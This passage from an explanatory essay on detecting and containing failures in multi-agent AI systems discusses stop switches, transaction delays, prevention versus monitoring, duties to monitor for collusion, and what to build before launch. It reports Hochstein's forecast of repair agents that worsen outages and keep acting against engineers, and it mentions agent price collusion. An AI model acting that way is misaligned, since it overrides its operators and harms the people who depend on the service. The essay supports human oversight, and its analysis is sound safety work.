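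The members have to agree on these powers beforehand. They also need rules for undoing transactions, because a company cannot reverse a deal alone once another company has acted on it. A waiting period before deals become final gives people time to respond to an alarm. In the formula, the delay raises $q$ without making the monitor any faster.

In the open tier, nobody can see the whole system or has the authority to stop it. Even counting the participants is difficult: Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people. Financial markets pause trading automatically when price movements are extreme, but agents on the open internet have no equivalent that works across platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's transactions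 to contain a failure. A company with agents in this tier can cap their spending and rate of action, refuse risky contacts or stay out altogether. These measures are likely to be a better use of resources than an elaborate detector for patterns the company cannot stop.

### Repairs that make things worse

Some engineers want agents to respond to faults because people are often too slow. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents should investigate and repair faults first, and call a person only for problems they cannot handle. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and the approach to work in many cases.

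But Hochstein predicts that the agents will eventually meet a problem too complex for them, try to repair it anyway, and make it worse before anyone calls an engineer. The engineers who take over will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed since. They may also have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

This is a forecast, and Hochstein reports no case of it happening. However, simpler automation made Amazon's October 2025 outage worse. Faulty health checks led it to remove working capacity until engineers switched the automation off. Hochstein expects language-model agents to be harder to deal with, because a control system that handles more situations has to be more complex, which makes its behaviour harder to predict when it fails. He thinks better models will make this problem worse.

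Automatic responses should therefore be limited and easy to reverse. For example, temporarily refusing new work is usually safer than rewriting a configuration. An operator could also let a repair agent try once before a person has to approve another attempt. The operator could also provide a stop switch that works without the agent's cooperation. Reid and colleagues recommend that the people overseeing agents have the authority to stop them, take away their tools, undo their pending actions and switch to manual operation.

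### Fewer agents, firmer limits and faster recovery

Detection also competes with other remedies for the same funding. Rushby recommends reducing ignorance about the system, removing or controlling unintended interactions, and building systems that can adapt when something goes wrong. The recommendations also include monitoring, which involves checking each component's behaviour against the requirements of the whole system and shutting down any component that fails the check.

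If one agent can do the work of five, the company should switch to one before it spends anything on detecting harmful patterns among the five, because a single agent has no others to interact with. Monitoring can still inform that decision by showing whether the team achieves enough to justify its extra cost. It is also useful if outside agents may join later. Reid and colleagues point out that a company could provide separate entrances for people and agents but could not make every agent use the right one.

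Prevention by design is usually better than detection when the mechanism is known and the fix is simple. A random delay spreads out the start times of electric-car chargers every night, whether or not anyone is monitoring them, while an alarm would go off only after a surge in demand had begun. Prevention is also better for irreversible harm, such as a leak of medical records. Rushby proposes strict partitioning, so that one component cannot overwrite another's memory or take all the processor time, but notes that components may still affect each other through the physical machine.

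Preventive measures can fail. Chen and colleagues attribute 24.5% of the serious AI incidents to configuration problems, including fixed limits that were too tight for a surge in traffic. In 5.4% of cases, engineers ended the incident by raising a limit. Barriers can also have unknown gaps, as with the two supposedly separate test environments that turned out to share a network. Detection can therefore support prevention by recording how often agents reach a limit and checking that blocked connections stay blocked. This takes much less work than recognising every possible harmful pattern.

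Engineers can prepare for recovery without predicting the cause of a failure. Some recovery measures work even if nobody notices the failure. For example, Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents a maximum lifespan, so that a forgotten agent eventually shuts down by itself. Other measures depend on detection. If agents have been storing false information in a shared memory, an operator can restore an earlier copy, but must know when the first false entry was made to choose a copy from before it.

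Good backups and a reliable restart may be enough for a system whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Detection becomes more valuable when failures can continue unnoticed, when recovery needs a trigger, or when nobody is sure that the preventive limits work.

### Is there a duty to monitor?

An operator may have no financial reason to detect a pattern that harms other people. The petrol stations earned more when margins rose, so a monitor for coordinated prices would have benefited drivers at the stations' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces require participants to monitor their agents for collusion and share the results.

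Reid and colleagues also report that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of agents' actions. These logs help investigators reconstruct a failure, but a company could keep perfect logs that nobody reads until customers complain. Detection also requires alarms and people to respond to them.

Britain's rules for electric-car chargers instead require a preventive measure, the random delay. An inspector can test a charger for the delay, but a general duty to detect emergent behaviour would be much harder to enforce unless it named the harmful patterns and set a time limit for finding them. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to determine how existing law applies to harm from interacting agents.

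### What to build before launch

Even if detection is worthwhile, a company could let the system run for a while and then add monitors where they prove necessary. One good reason to wait is that engineers do not yet know which patterns will matter, and staff may just learn to ignore alarms based on guesses. Ganatra and colleagues found that what engineers needed to monitor depended strongly on how mature the service was.

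Some parts of detection are much harder to add later. Engineers cannot fill gaps in old logs, and a stop control may require changes to every agent. In a shared marketplace, every member would have to accept it. Reid and colleagues argue that pauses and monitoring that cover a whole population of agents are cheaper to build while the systems are forming, and may be impossible to add once they operate at scale. They give no cost figures, but their judgement is plausible because each new member is another party that has to agree.

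Before launch, a company can build the records, the stop controls and a few alarms for service-wide measures such as delay, cost and failed requests. It can add more specialised alarms as it learns how the system behaves. This costs less than trying to detect everything from the first day, and the company will have the records it needs if there is an outage.

The requirements should cover the response as well as the alarm. For example, the insurance company might require an alarm within ten minutes when a claim returns to a department for the second time, and require that the person on duty can pause both agents involved. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known failures among the cases that staff review and measuring how many they catch. The company could plant a circling claim, both day and night, and time how long somebody takes to stop it. If nobody can respond at night, the company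 could have the software hold until morning any claim that returns twice.
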